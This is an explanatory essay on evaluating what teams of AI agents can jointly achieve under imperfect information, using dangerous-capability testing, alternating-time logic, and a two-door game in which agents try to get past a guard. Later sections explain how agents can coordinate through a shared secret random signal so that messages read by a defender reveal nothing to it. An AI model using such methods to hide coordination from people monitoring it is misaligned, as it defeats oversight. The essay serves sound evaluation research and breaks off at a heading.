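# Measuring what teams of AI agents can do together when information is incomplete

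## Dangerous-capability tests and teams of AI agents

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do something seriously harmful, regardless of whether it is inclined to. Testers typically look at cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but also at deception, manipulation and the ability to do AI research autonomously. Developers run these tests on their own models, as do government institutes and independent auditors. Most of the tests evaluate one system working alone. Some AI systems now work in teams, whose results are harder to interpret because each member may see only part of the situation and may have to act before it knows what the others are doing.

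### What the tests are for

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer that the Washington think tank CSIS published in the summer of 2026, Carter Musheno asks what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. By this account, even an impressive capability is dangerous only when it weakens something that had kept that actor from causing harm.

Musheno's biological example shows how much a test's result depends on the outcome the tester picks. In one study, people without expertise who used a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. These results are compatible because writing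 a protocol and carrying it out are different outcomes. "Good at virology" is therefore too vague for a test to confirm. A tester has to specify the outcome, who is trying to reach it, and what help they have.

Dangerous-capability tests determine whether developers can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an overview of safety research priorities, explains that companies and regulators usually set risk thresholds, often in terms of evaluation results, and that a system that crosses one calls for a specific action, such as new safeguards. A system that could give malicious users substantial help with cyberattacks might count as an unacceptable risk.

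The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. When the chapter was released in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects those developers to test their models.

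Errors in either direction can do harm. If a test misses an ability, a dangerous system may be released without the safeguards it needs. If a test reports an ability the system lacks, a company may hold back a useful product, and people may take the next warning less seriously. As Singapore AISI points out, most evaluations underestimate the worst case, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could produce. A team test can also overestimate ability, because the agents may succeed by luck.

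### Capability, propensity and performance

Testers distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them.

A model can do what its user wants and still be dangerous, for example by helping a criminal. Even a model that refuses all criminal requests may still have the skill to fulfill them, and somebody may find a way around the refusals. Some testers therefore work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the safeguards that make it refuse, or give the model extra tools. This effort to bring out a system's best performance is called elicitation.

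Capability also differs from performance, which is what happened in a particular run. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin extend philosophers' long debate about human ability to AI. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They are defining general ability, as in "Jian can hit a home run", rather than ability on one occasion, as in "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch".

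Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that a failed run does not show that the ability is missing. A successful run doesn't prove the ability either, because it may be luck, as when somebody who has never held a bat before hits the ball once. This second point matters at least as much when testing teams.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a made-up example. A model attempts ten tasks four times each. At first it solves nine of them every time and the tenth never, so it scores 90%. Suppose it then gets worse. It might lose three tasks outright, solving six every time and the other four never. Or it might still solve all nine tasks on some attempts, but none of them on all four. The share of tasks it solves at least once would then stay at 90%, while the share it solves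 every time would drop to zero. The average score can be the same in both cases. If the unreliable model solves six tasks on three attempts out of four and three others on two, it scores 60%, the same as the model that lost three tasks outright.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible for a model only if the probability of success exceeds zero by a set margin, which rules out lucky guesses. Even a model that fails all of 128 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

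It isn't obvious where that margin should lie for safety purposes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that succeeds three times in four. Such an agent has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and an over 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. A bank that wants an agent to serve its customers should care about the first figure, while an attacker who can try again cares about the second, unless the first failure alerts the target.

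### Agents and harnesses

An AI agent, in the sense that matters here, starts from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe a loop with three steps. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through whatever tools it has, and observes what came of it. Then it goes round again. The loop is what separates an agent from a model that answers a question and stops, since the agent can try something, see it fail and try something else. ("Plans" here means only that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.)

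A model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to turn that text into a web search or a computer command and return the result. Reid and colleagues use a separate word, scaffold, for the part that supplies tools and memory. Anthropic uses the two words interchangeably, and in that broad sense the harness is all the software that gives agents their tools, messages, roles and budgets.

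Tests of an agent always measure its model and harness together, so a better harness can raise the score without any change to the model. This makes it hard to state a model's abilities in a single number, and testers are still working out what to do about it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial by government bodies from Singapore, the United Kingdom, Japan and several other countries. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the testers used a very simple harness, with a choice of simulated tools and a prompt to think step by step and plan before using them. They mainly wanted to learn about method, because agent testing was so new, and put less weight on the scores.

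### Two ways to build a team

An agent team is several agents working towards one goal. The agents are often copies of the same model, but each running copy has its own context, which is the text it is currently working from, so one copy can have information that another lacks. Copies can share information only through a channel that the harness provides, such as a message or a file that both can read.

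Builders commonly arrange such a team in one of two ways. The first is to put a lead agent in charge of subagents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of reviewing a change to a program, where the lead sends one subagent to look for security holes, another to check the architecture, and so on, then combines their reports. Each subagent does its bounded job, returns its findings and ends. The weak point is the lead, because if the security subagent finds a flaw that bears on the architecture, the lead has to notice the connection and pass the information on. Details tend to get lost after several such handoffs.

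They can also build a team of peers that message each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental version of this in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. One session starts and coordinates the team, but the teammates work independently, write to each other directly, and can pick their next task from a shared list. No single agent has to relay everything. However, two agents may edit the same file or make incompatible changes without information about each other's work.

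The two designs raise different questions for a tester. A lead agent with subagents is similar to a single agent with unusually clever tools, and current models are fairly good at using tools. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that they struggle to treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A team of peers can therefore be much weaker than its members' individual scores suggest, though it can also be stronger if the members divide the work well.

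Teams of either sort were still unusual in ordinary business in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and found that few had set out to make agents coordinate, with programming tools as the main exception. Misuse and accidents occurred even without wide adoption. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes three prominent security incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved several agents working together, and criticizes current evaluations for mostly failing to measure what groups of agents can do.

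### Acting at once and seeing only part

Simultaneous moves are choices that people make before they can see each other's. Two strangers who meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side have made simultaneous moves. Sealed bids for a house are also simultaneous, even if one arrives on Monday and another on Thursday, because no bidder sees the other bids before making their own.

Agents that run on the same model and start work in nearly the same situation tend to do the same thing. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents came online at the same time to build a computer game, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop", without being told to. The duplicate names were a nuisance, but in a task that rewards agents for matching each other, the same tendency would look like excellent teamwork.

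Imperfect information means that some participants cannot observe part of the current state. Card players, for example, see their own hands and have to guess at the rest. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it couldn't observe. It had only the reports of four scouts, who each covered a different but overlapping part of the truth. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent was not warned that any of them might be unreliable.

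The two difficulties are separate. The strangers in the corridor can see everything except each other's next step. The agent with the scouts didn't have to coordinate its choice with anyone, but it didn't know enough. A team breaking into a guarded network could easily face both difficulties.

### The two-door game

A toy example contains both difficulties and is small enough to work out by hand. Two agents must each go through one of two doors, left or right, without seeing which door the other chooses. There may be a guard, who can watch only one door. The agents succeed only if both go through the same door and no guard is watching it. The doors could represent two routes into a computer network that both agents have to attack together, and the guard could represent a defender with enough staff to monitor one route.

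The game comes in three variants:

- There is no guard, and the agents cannot send each other messages. All they have to do is pick the same door.
- There is a guard, who chooses a door at the same moment as the agents choose theirs. The guard can't see their choices and they can't see the guard's.
- There is a guard who has already taken up a position and will not move. One agent can see where the guard is. The other cannot.

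In the two guarded variants, a tester also has to specify what messages the agents may exchange and when, because changing these rules creates a different game.

If both agents in one of these games go through the same unguarded door, the log records a success. The entry would be the same whether they followed a sound plan, shared a habit of going left, or made blind guesses that happened to agree. Joint ability in the strict sense means that the team can bring about the outcome whatever anyone outside it does, and the entry doesn't show that. Real tests involve more choices, and the obstacles are often harder to spot, but a recorded success still doesn't show whether the team has this ability.

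## Ability defined as a guaranteed outcome

Two closely related systems of logic define joint ability precisely. Marc Pauly's Coalition Logic covers a single round of simultaneous moves, while Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, covers games of any length. Both use the strict sense of ability, in which a group must be able to guarantee the outcome whatever outsiders do.

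Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, starts from a problem with describing agents one at a time. If one agent can bring about one state and another agent can bring about a different one, separate descriptions of the two don't determine what happens when both act at once. A model therefore has to assign a result to every combination of their actions.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents a logic, ATL, for checking the design of systems that depend partly on things outside them. One of its examples is a processor that must never lose access to a memory cell for good. In an earlier logic, engineers could state that all the processors could always cooperate so that this one eventually got access. In ATL, they can state that it can get access even if the others don't cooperate. When a team of AI agents succeeds once in a test,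 that is evidence only of the weaker claim, that success is possible with cooperation, because others outside the team may have happened to help, as when a guard stands at the wrong door.

### The game and the definition

Both logics describe a situation as a concurrent game structure, which has four main parts:

- a set of agents, including everyone whose choices matter, so defenders count as well as the team;
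- a set of states, with a list of the facts that are true in each;
- the actions available to each agent in each state (always at least one);
- a transition function, written δ, which takes a state and one action from every agent and returns the next state.

The two-door game with a guard who chooses at the same moment as the team has three agents: a, b and the guard. Each can choose left or right in the starting state. The transition function encodes the rules of the game and leads to a success state or a failure state.

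A strategy in ATL is a rule that gives an agent's action for every sequence of states the game might have passed through so far. A joint strategy gives one such rule to each member of a team. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, where A is a team and φ is an outcome, means that A has a joint strategy that ensures φ. For a single round, the exact condition is:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in state q if there is a joint action α for A such that, for every joint action β of everyone else, φ is true in δ(q, α, β).

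Because "there is" comes before "for every", the team has to settle on one α that works against every β. Alur and his co-authors describe this as a contest in which an antagonist picks the outsiders' moves after the team has picked its own. The guard in the two-door game can't see what the agents choose, but a guarantee has to hold even if the guard happens to guess right. That is no easier than guaranteeing success against a guard who can see their choices.

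A program can work out whether a team is able to reach a goal, however many rounds it takes. It starts with the states where the goal is already true, adds every state from which the team can force the game into that set in one round, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. Alur and colleagues show that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the game structure, but game structures get very large. A system with just thirty on-off switches has over a billion states, so writing down the full structure of a real computer network is impractical.

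### One table worked through

The two-door game is small enough to write down. This table gives the result for every combination of choices when there is a guard:

| Choices of a and b | Guard chooses left | Guard chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | failure | success |
| a left, b right | failure | failure |
| a right, b left | failure | failure |
| Both right | success | failure |

The team picks the row and the guard picks the column. To have the ability to succeed, the team needs a row with a success in both columns. There isn't one, so ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩success is false. Without the guard, the table would have only one column, with a success in the "both left" and "both right" rows. The team could guarantee success by picking either of these rows, so it would have the ability.

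The guard also cannot guarantee the result it wants, because that would require a column with a failure in every row, and each column contains a success. So if a safety test shows that attackers cannot guarantee a break-in, it does not follow that the defender can prevent one.

Other coalitions do have abilities in this game. Agent a and the guard can guarantee failure by both choosing left. The two agents can also guarantee failure by going through different doors. All three together can guarantee success.

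If the guard has already taken up a position, there are two possible starting states, one for each column. Each column contains a success, so ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩success is true in both states. But the agent who can't see the guard doesn't know which column it is in, so it would need a uniform strategy, one that prescribes the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. The original version of ATL does not require strategies to be uniform.

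Records of what happened are a poor guide to abilities of this kind, even when they are complete. Alur and his co-authors describe a process that controls a true-or-false variable, x, and an environment that controls another, y. In one version of the game, the environment has to choose y without regard to what the process is doing to x at that moment. In another version, it can also choose to make y match the new value of x. The same sequences of states are possible in both versions, but the environment can keep the two variables equal forever only in the second. A list of all possible sequences therefore does not show which outcomes the environment can guarantee.

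### Two laws of joint ability

The first law is that a team that can guarantee a goal can also guarantee any weaker goal. In symbols, if φ implies ψ, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ implies ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, because the same joint strategy works for both. For example, a team that can guarantee stealing the payroll file can guarantee stealing some file. A test that demonstrates an ability therefore also covers every weaker goal, and a team that cannot guarantee a goal cannot guarantee any stronger one.

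The law for combining abilities concerns separate teams, with no members in common. If team A can guarantee φ and team B can guarantee ψ, then the two together can guarantee both:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ together imply ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩(φ and ψ).

A's strategy works whatever outsiders do, including when B's members carry out their own strategy, and the same holds for B's strategy, so the two teams can guarantee both outcomes at once. This requires that the teams share no members. In the two-door game without a guard, a and b can guarantee that they both go left, or that they both go right, but they can't guarantee the two outcomes together.

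This definition also means that two separate teams can never guarantee contradictory outcomes. If the attackers can guarantee a break-in, the defenders cannot guarantee that they will prevent it.

Combining the abilities of two separate teams assumes that if each team has a joint action available, they can always take both actions together. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) calls this assumption the independence of agents. It could easily fail for AI agents that share resources. For example, if two agents share a login that allows only one session at a time, either can log in, but not both at once. A modeller could restore independence by letting both agents try and adding a rule for what happens when they try at the same time. But then neither agent could guarantee logging in by itself, so there would be no separate abilities to combine.

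Both laws also assume that team members can agree on a plan. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (Hawke, 2017) shows that the laws fail for teams that cannot communicate.

By similar reasoning, a team cannot lose an ability by gaining a member, because the old members' strategy works whatever the newcomer does. The team may still perform worse. A project can slow down as more people join it, and a team of AI agents can get worse if the newcomer's messages distract the others. In these cases, the team still has its winning strategy available but has stopped using it.

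### Danger as a harmful strategy

*Reasoning about Welfare-Affecting Capabilities in Concurrent Games* (Li and Lorini, 2026) uses this framework to define danger. It adds preferences to the game, so each agent ranks all the ways the game could go. One coalition is a danger to another if it has a harmful strategy, one that guarantees the worst possible outcome for every member of the other coalition.

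The paper's example has three robots and three rooms in a row. Robot 0 starts in the middle room, and its goal is to reach a charging station. Each of the other two rooms has one. Robot 1 guards the way into the right-hand room and robot 2 the way into the left-hand room. If both guards block the way forever, robot 0 never charges, which is its worst outcome. So robots 1 and 2 together are a danger to robot 0. Robot 1 alone can only keep it out of one room, which doesn't guarantee the worst outcome.

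Whether a coalition is dangerous can change during the game. Robots 1 and 2 have the goal of keeping robot 0 away from the chargers. At the start, robot 0 is no danger to them because they can block both ways in. If robot 1 leaves its side open and robot 0 gets in, they have lost. A test that starts with all the defences in place may therefore miss what the same agents could do after a defender makes one mistake.

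Philosophers disagree about whether danger depends on how likely harm is or only on whether it is possible. Li and Lorini hold that possibility is enough. They define a coalition as a danger if it has a harmful strategy, even if it has no wish to hurt anyone. Dangerous-capability evaluations rest on the same idea, since they set aside what a system is inclined to do. The law about combining abilities also applies to harm. If two separate coalitions are each a danger to somebody, together they are a danger to all of their potential victims.

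The definition is demanding in other ways. A coalition would not count as a danger if it could guarantee only the second-worst outcome for its victims, or if it could bring about the worst outcome against any defence but only nine times out of ten.

### When a guarantee is too much to ask

Bulling and Jamroga (2009), in *What Agents Can Probably Enforce*, object that ATL is "all-or-nothing". They accept that this suits life-critical systems, security protocols and space missions, where nothing can be allowed to go wrong. Elsewhere, a reasonable chance of success is often good enough. It also seems wrong to assume that everyone outside the team will be as hostile as possible, since they may be friendly, indifferent or not very capable.

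This objection is stronger for dangerous-capability tests. Requiring a guarantee is cautious when engineers assess a safety system, but it can lead testers to underestimate a team of attackers. Attackers who could get past most real defenders would count as unable if some ideal defender could stop them.

One reply is to add a probability to the definition. In *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024) study a version of ATL in which both the agents and the world may behave randomly. A team can secure φ with probability p if it has a joint strategy that makes φ true with probability at least p, whatever strategy the outsiders use. The outsiders may know the team's strategy, including its probabilities, but not how the random choices will turn out. The largest p with which a team can secure φ is its guaranteed success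 probability.

Security games show why this is useful. In these games, defenders choose which targets to cover and an attacker chooses one to hit. One application is protecting wildlife from poachers. Suppose a defender has three patrols for ten targets. Any fixed assignment leaves seven targets open, so the defender can't guarantee stopping an attack. But if the defender picks three targets at random each day, they have a 30% chance of stopping an attack, whichever target the attacker picks.

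The two-door game with a guard works similarly. Let a go left with probability x and b go left with probability y, each deciding independently. If the guard chooses right, the team succeeds with probability xy. If the guard chooses left, it succeeds with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of these two probabilities is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y). Since x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are each at most 1/4, the product is at most 1/16, so the smaller of the two probabilities is at most 1/4. The team gets exactly 1/4 in both cases if each agent tosses a fair coin. Its guaranteed success probability with independent choices is therefore 1/4, whereas under the all-or-nothing definition it lacked the ability.

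The first law still holds after this change, but combining abilities can now lower the guaranteed probability of success. If one team can secure φ with probability p and a separate team can secure ψ with probability q, together they can secure both with probability at least p + q − 1, because the chance that either goal fails is at most (1 − p) + (1 − q). For example, two teams that each succeed with probability 0.9 can secure both goals with probability at least 0.8, but if each succeeds with probability 0.5, they may have no chance of achieving both.

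Bulling and Jamroga go further and ask how well a team can do against opponents who behave as predicted, rather than in the worst case. In their example, an agent cannot guarantee either of two outcomes, because the result depends on what a second agent does. But the second agent is known to pick one of its two actions seven times out of ten, so the first agent can get whichever outcome it prefers with probability 0.7. Likewise, if the guard watches the left door on 70% of nights, a and b can both go right and expect to succeed 70% of the time. That figure depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and it drops to zero if the guard notices the pattern and moves to the right door. I expect this would happen sooner with a professional security team than with a neglected server, so a tester who uses a predicted opponent should name the opponent.

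The model's probabilities may also be wrong. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) look for strategies that still work when these probabilities are only estimates. In their example, two companies share a river, and each either treats its wastewater or dumps it. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its waste, the quality rises or falls with equal probability. A company that treats its waste can therefore guarantee a 0.5 probability of improvement in the next step, whatever its neighbour does. If that estimate could be off by 0.05, the company can guarantee only 0.45.

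### Having a winning strategy and playing it

These definitions all depend on the game and ignore who is playing it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random, so it could in principle produce any text that a frontier model could. If the actions in a game are pieces of text, a team of UNIFORMs has the same actions available as a team of frontier models, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true of both teams or of neither. For example, if some series of commands would break into a network whatever the defenders did, both teams have a winning strategy, but only the frontier models have a realistic chance of playing it.

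A tester needs to know whether this particular team would find and play a winning strategy, which is a separate question from whether one exists in the game.

Harding and Sharadin's account of capability addresses the second question. They hold that a model can do something if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and settings, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model counts as "trying" to do something when its output is best explained as being directed at doing that thing, which doesn't require the model to have intentions.

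As a practical test, they propose counting an output as an attempt at a task if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but if the user changes 23 to 24, the model still answers 57, so it wasn't adding. To evaluate a model, a tester runs many such questions under several sets of conditions, throws out the answers that weren't attempts, and checks whether the rest are reliably correct under at least one set. The evidence gets weaker as the tester throws out more answers.

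The same test could be used on the two-door game when one agent sees the guard and can message the other. Both agents should switch doors when the guard moves to the other one, but renaming the doors should not change where they go. If the pair keeps going left after the guard has moved there, it was following a habit, even if it had succeeded many times before.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats reliability as part of a capability, which it defines as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items.

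Hawke imagines two allied generals who can communicate and would win if they attacked together, but one of them wrongly believes that her ally's army is incompetent and that her own can win alone. He concludes that the generals cannot enforce a victory, and thinks it makes little difference whether one says that they lack the ability or that they have it but don't know how to use it. The distinction matters a lot in a safety test, because someone could correct the general's mistake in one sentence, whereas no advice would help if there were no winning plan.

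### What elicitation can and cannot add

Elicitation is meant to close the gap between the strategies available to a team and the ones it plays. Harding and Sharadin point out that better prompts, worked examples and different ways of sampling a model's answers can raise its scores without changing its capabilities. In their terms, testers who use these methods are searching for the background conditions under which the model does best.

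The logic gives an upper limit on what that search can find. No strategy's worst-case success probability can exceed the team's guaranteed success probability, which is the best worst-case result that any available strategy achieves. If a and b choose independently and the guard plays well, no prompt will get them above 1/4. A score of 40% over many runs would mean that the guard was playing badly or that the agents had some way of coordinating that the tester had left out of the model. A score of 60% would suggest that the guard was playing badly, because even perfectly coordinated agents succeed only half the time against a guard who plays well.

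Changing the harness can raise the ceiling, because a new tool or message channel gives the agents new actions or information and so creates a different game. Safeguards can lower it in the same way. Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output. They conclude that the model keeps the ability in general but lacks it in that deployment. In a game structure, the filter would remove the harmful actions.

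When a team fails although a winning strategy exists, there are at least two possible explanations: the agents may not be good enough to find the strategy, or the testers may not have elicited it. More effort at elicitation can help to tell these apart, but a prompt can also give away too much. If it tells both agents to go left in the unguarded game, they will probably succeed every time, but the test will mainly show that they can follow an instruction. Such a prompt may be fair for a simple task, since any real attacker could write it, but if the attack is complicated, a test whose prompt contains the whole plan would mostly measure the prompt writer's skill.

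Testers therefore need to report what they supplied. Carro and colleagues list what a description of the tested system's circumstances should include, such as its settings, tools and limits on tokens or queries. For a team, the description should also cover which messages the agents could send, what roles they had, and how much of the plan came from the prompt.

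## Simultaneous moves and wins that are luck

In matching pennies, two players each put down a penny without seeing the other's choice. One of them, the matcher, wins if the coins show the same face, and the opponent wins if they differ. A player who saw the other's coin first could always win, the matcher by copying it and the opponent by putting down the other face. Since they choose without seeing, and each face loses to one of the other player's two choices, neither has a move that wins whatever the other does.

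The matcher therefore can't force a match and the opponent can't prevent one, so luck decides who wins each round. By contrast, in a game like noughts and crosses, where players take turns and see the whole board, either one side can force a given result or the other side can prevent it. The two-door game is like matching pennies when the guard moves at the same moment as the team, since neither side can guarantee the result it wants.

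### What one hit proves

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that one lucky success does not show an ability. A hopeless darts player may throw once and hit the bullseye. The hit proves that a bullseye was possible, because whatever happens is possible. If ability only meant that success was possible, the hit would also prove that this player has the ability to hit bullseyes. Kenny concluded that the usual logic of possibility cannot be the logic of ability.

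He had another argument for this. A darts player might be good enough to hit the board every time, but not good enough to choose where on the board the dart lands. Every throw hits the top half or the bottom half, so the player can hit one or the other, but can't hit either particular half at will. Possibility is different, because if it is possible that one of two things happens, then at least one of them is possible. The matcher is like the darts player. The coins always match or differ, so the matcher can guarantee "match or differ", but can't guarantee either result by itself. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is consistent with Kenny's view on both points.

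Everyday speech is less strict. After a fluke, the player can say "I was able to hit the bullseye on that throw", and it sounds true. Some philosophers take this as evidence that success on an occasion implies ability on that occasion. A safety tester can accept that conclusion, because deployment decisions depend on what the team would do on other occasions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Romy Jaster that allows for both flukes and unlucky misses. Roughly, people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. This works for a golfer's putting because the hole stays in one place. It is harder to say which proportion matters when there is an opponent. Bulling and Jamroga consider counting the opponent's possible replies, so that a strategy that beats half of them scores 50%. They point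 out that this assumes the opponent picks a reply at random. In the two-door game, "both go left" beats one of the guard's two moves, but a guard who expects it will stop it every time.

### Mixed strategies and the formula

Players can avoid being predictable by choosing at random. A player using a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each ordinary strategy and then draws one of them. If the matcher tosses a fair coin, the pennies match with probability 1/2, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, the matcher cannot do better than 1/2. Luck still decides each round, but either player can ensure that the pennies match half the time in the long run. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that, in any finite game between two players with opposite interests, the best average result one player can guarantee by mixing strategies equals the limit the other can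 impose.

The same idea gives an exact formula for a team's guaranteed success probability:

v = max over σ in Σ of [ min over τ and q of P(success | σ, τ, q) ]

Σ is the set of joint strategies the team may use, and σ is one of them. τ is a strategy for everyone outside the team, and q is a hidden state, such as the position of a guard who has already chosen a door. For each σ, the formula takes the lowest chance of success over all τ and q. It then picks the σ that makes this chance highest.

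As before, the opponent may know σ but not how the coins will land. It is enough to check opponents who don't randomise, because randomising only averages the results of several fixed choices, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest result.

The set Σ contains all the assumptions about coordination. If agents can't communicate and share no random signal, Σ contains only strategies in which each agent randomizes independently. A tester who includes strategies the real agents can't carry out will get a higher v.

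### Three answers for the two-door game

If both agents see where the guard is before they move, their guaranteed success probability is 1. They still need a rule for using what they see, such as "take the door the guard isn't watching". This rule is obvious with two doors, since only one is unguarded, but with three doors and one guard they would have to agree in advance which of the two unguarded doors to take.

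Now suppose the guard and the agents move at the same time, and the agents have a shared random signal, a random value that all team members see and the opponent does not. The signal is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and the agents agree to go left on 0 and right on 1. Whichever door the guard watches, the agents go through the other one half the time, so they can secure a win probability of 1/2. They can't secure more, because a guard who chooses a door by tossing a fair coin will stop at least half of all attempts, however well the agents coordinate.

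Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, describes such a team as writing several complete joint plans, sealing each in an envelope and drawing one just before play. The members can do this without meeting if they both feed the time on a shared clock into the same random number generator and open the envelope it picks, as long as the guard can't repeat the calculation. AI agents could instead use a random string included in both prompts but hidden from the guard, or one agent could flip a coin and send the other the result in a private message.

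Without a shared signal, each agent must draw independently. The earlier calculation gave two agents a 1/4 chance of winning. For n agents who must all go through the same unguarded door, the chance is 2⁻ⁿ.

Let agent i go left with probability pᵢ. All of them go left with probability L = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, and all of them go right with probability R = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ). Multiplying these together and pairing the factors for each agent gives

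L × R = p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ(1 − pₙ).

Each p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it is at most 1/4, and the whole product is at most 4⁻ⁿ. The smaller of L and R is therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ, because if both were larger, their product would be larger than 4⁻ⁿ. A guard who knows the probabilities watches the door that the team is more likely to use, which leaves the team with the smaller probability of winning. If every agent tosses a fair coin, L and R are both 2⁻ⁿ, so this is the highest probability of winning that the team can guarantee.

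| Number of agents | All see the guard first | Shared random signal | Independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |

Two agents who toss separate coins win only if they pick the same door and the guard picks the other one. Each happens half the time. A shared signal lets the agents pick the same door without luck, but they still need luck with the guard's choice, so their chance of winning is 1/2. Hawke describes two generals who will win if they attack at the same time but have no way to agree on a time. They need luck only to match each other, a problem that arises even without an opponent.

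Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, find the same pattern in a game that amounts to choosing among m doors, only one of which the opponent leaves open. If a team member sees which door is open and can tell the others, the team always succeeds. If the team can only agree on a plan beforehand, it can guarantee a 1/m chance of success. If k members have to go through the open door and choose independently, they can guarantee only a 1/mᵏ chance.

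### Why a public convention does not help

Without a guard, a convention solves the two-door game. If it is well known that everybody goes left, both agents go left and always succeed. But a guard who knows the convention will watch the left door, and the agents will never succeed.

A more elaborate convention doesn't help either. Suppose the agents go left on days when the newspaper's main headline has an even number of words. A guard who reads the same newspaper and knows the rule can predict where they will go. Even if the headline only changes each agent's probability of going left, their draws on any given day are still independent. The proof above applies to each headline separately, so the guard can hold the team to 2⁻ⁿ every day, and therefore on average.

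A convention such as "always left" may work until the guard discovers it by watching a few runs. A fresh random signal doesn't have this weakness, because knowing the past draws doesn't help the guard predict the next one.

This matters for teams made of copies of one model. If two copies each go left 90% of the time and choose independently, they pick the same door 82% of the time, which looks like good coordination. Against a guard who tosses a coin they succeed 41% of the time, well above the 25% that two coin-tossing agents would get. But if the guard has noticed their habit and watches the left door, they succeed only when both go right, which happens 1% of the time. Anyone who can run the same model can discover the habit, so the target of an attack might well discover it.

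A secret signal shared by teammates can also make public messages useful. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one agent sees a random bit and can send a one-bit message that both its teammate and the opponent hear. The teammate and the opponent then guess the original bit, and the team wins if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. Without a shared secret, a message that helps the teammate helps the opponent just as much, and the team can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning. If the two agents share a secret coin toss, the sender can tell the truth on heads and lie on tails. The teammate can then always work out the bit, while the opponent learns nothing about it and is wrong half the time, so the team wins with probability 1/2. Letting a defender read the agents' messages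 during a test therefore doesn't necessarily make those messages useless to the team.

### Team-maxmin equilibrium

The study of such teams goes back to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997). In its setting, several players with the same goal face one opponent. They can agree on the probabilities each will use, but must make their random draws independently. A team-maxmin equilibrium is the choice of probabilities that gives the best worst-case result for the team, together with a suitable response by the opponent. In the equilibrium of the two-door game, everybody tosses a fair coin. The team's equilibrium result is the value of the formula above when Σ contains only independent strategies.

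It is also a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Von Stengel and Koller proved that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team. Others can be much worse, as shown by an example in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016), which is the two-door game with the opponent's moves relabelled. Suppose both agents always go left and the guard always watches the left door. The team never succeeds, but neither agent can fix this by itself, because going right alone fails too. A team of AI agents that improves by adjusting one member at a time could get stuck there, even though changing both at once would help.

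### Who can predict whom

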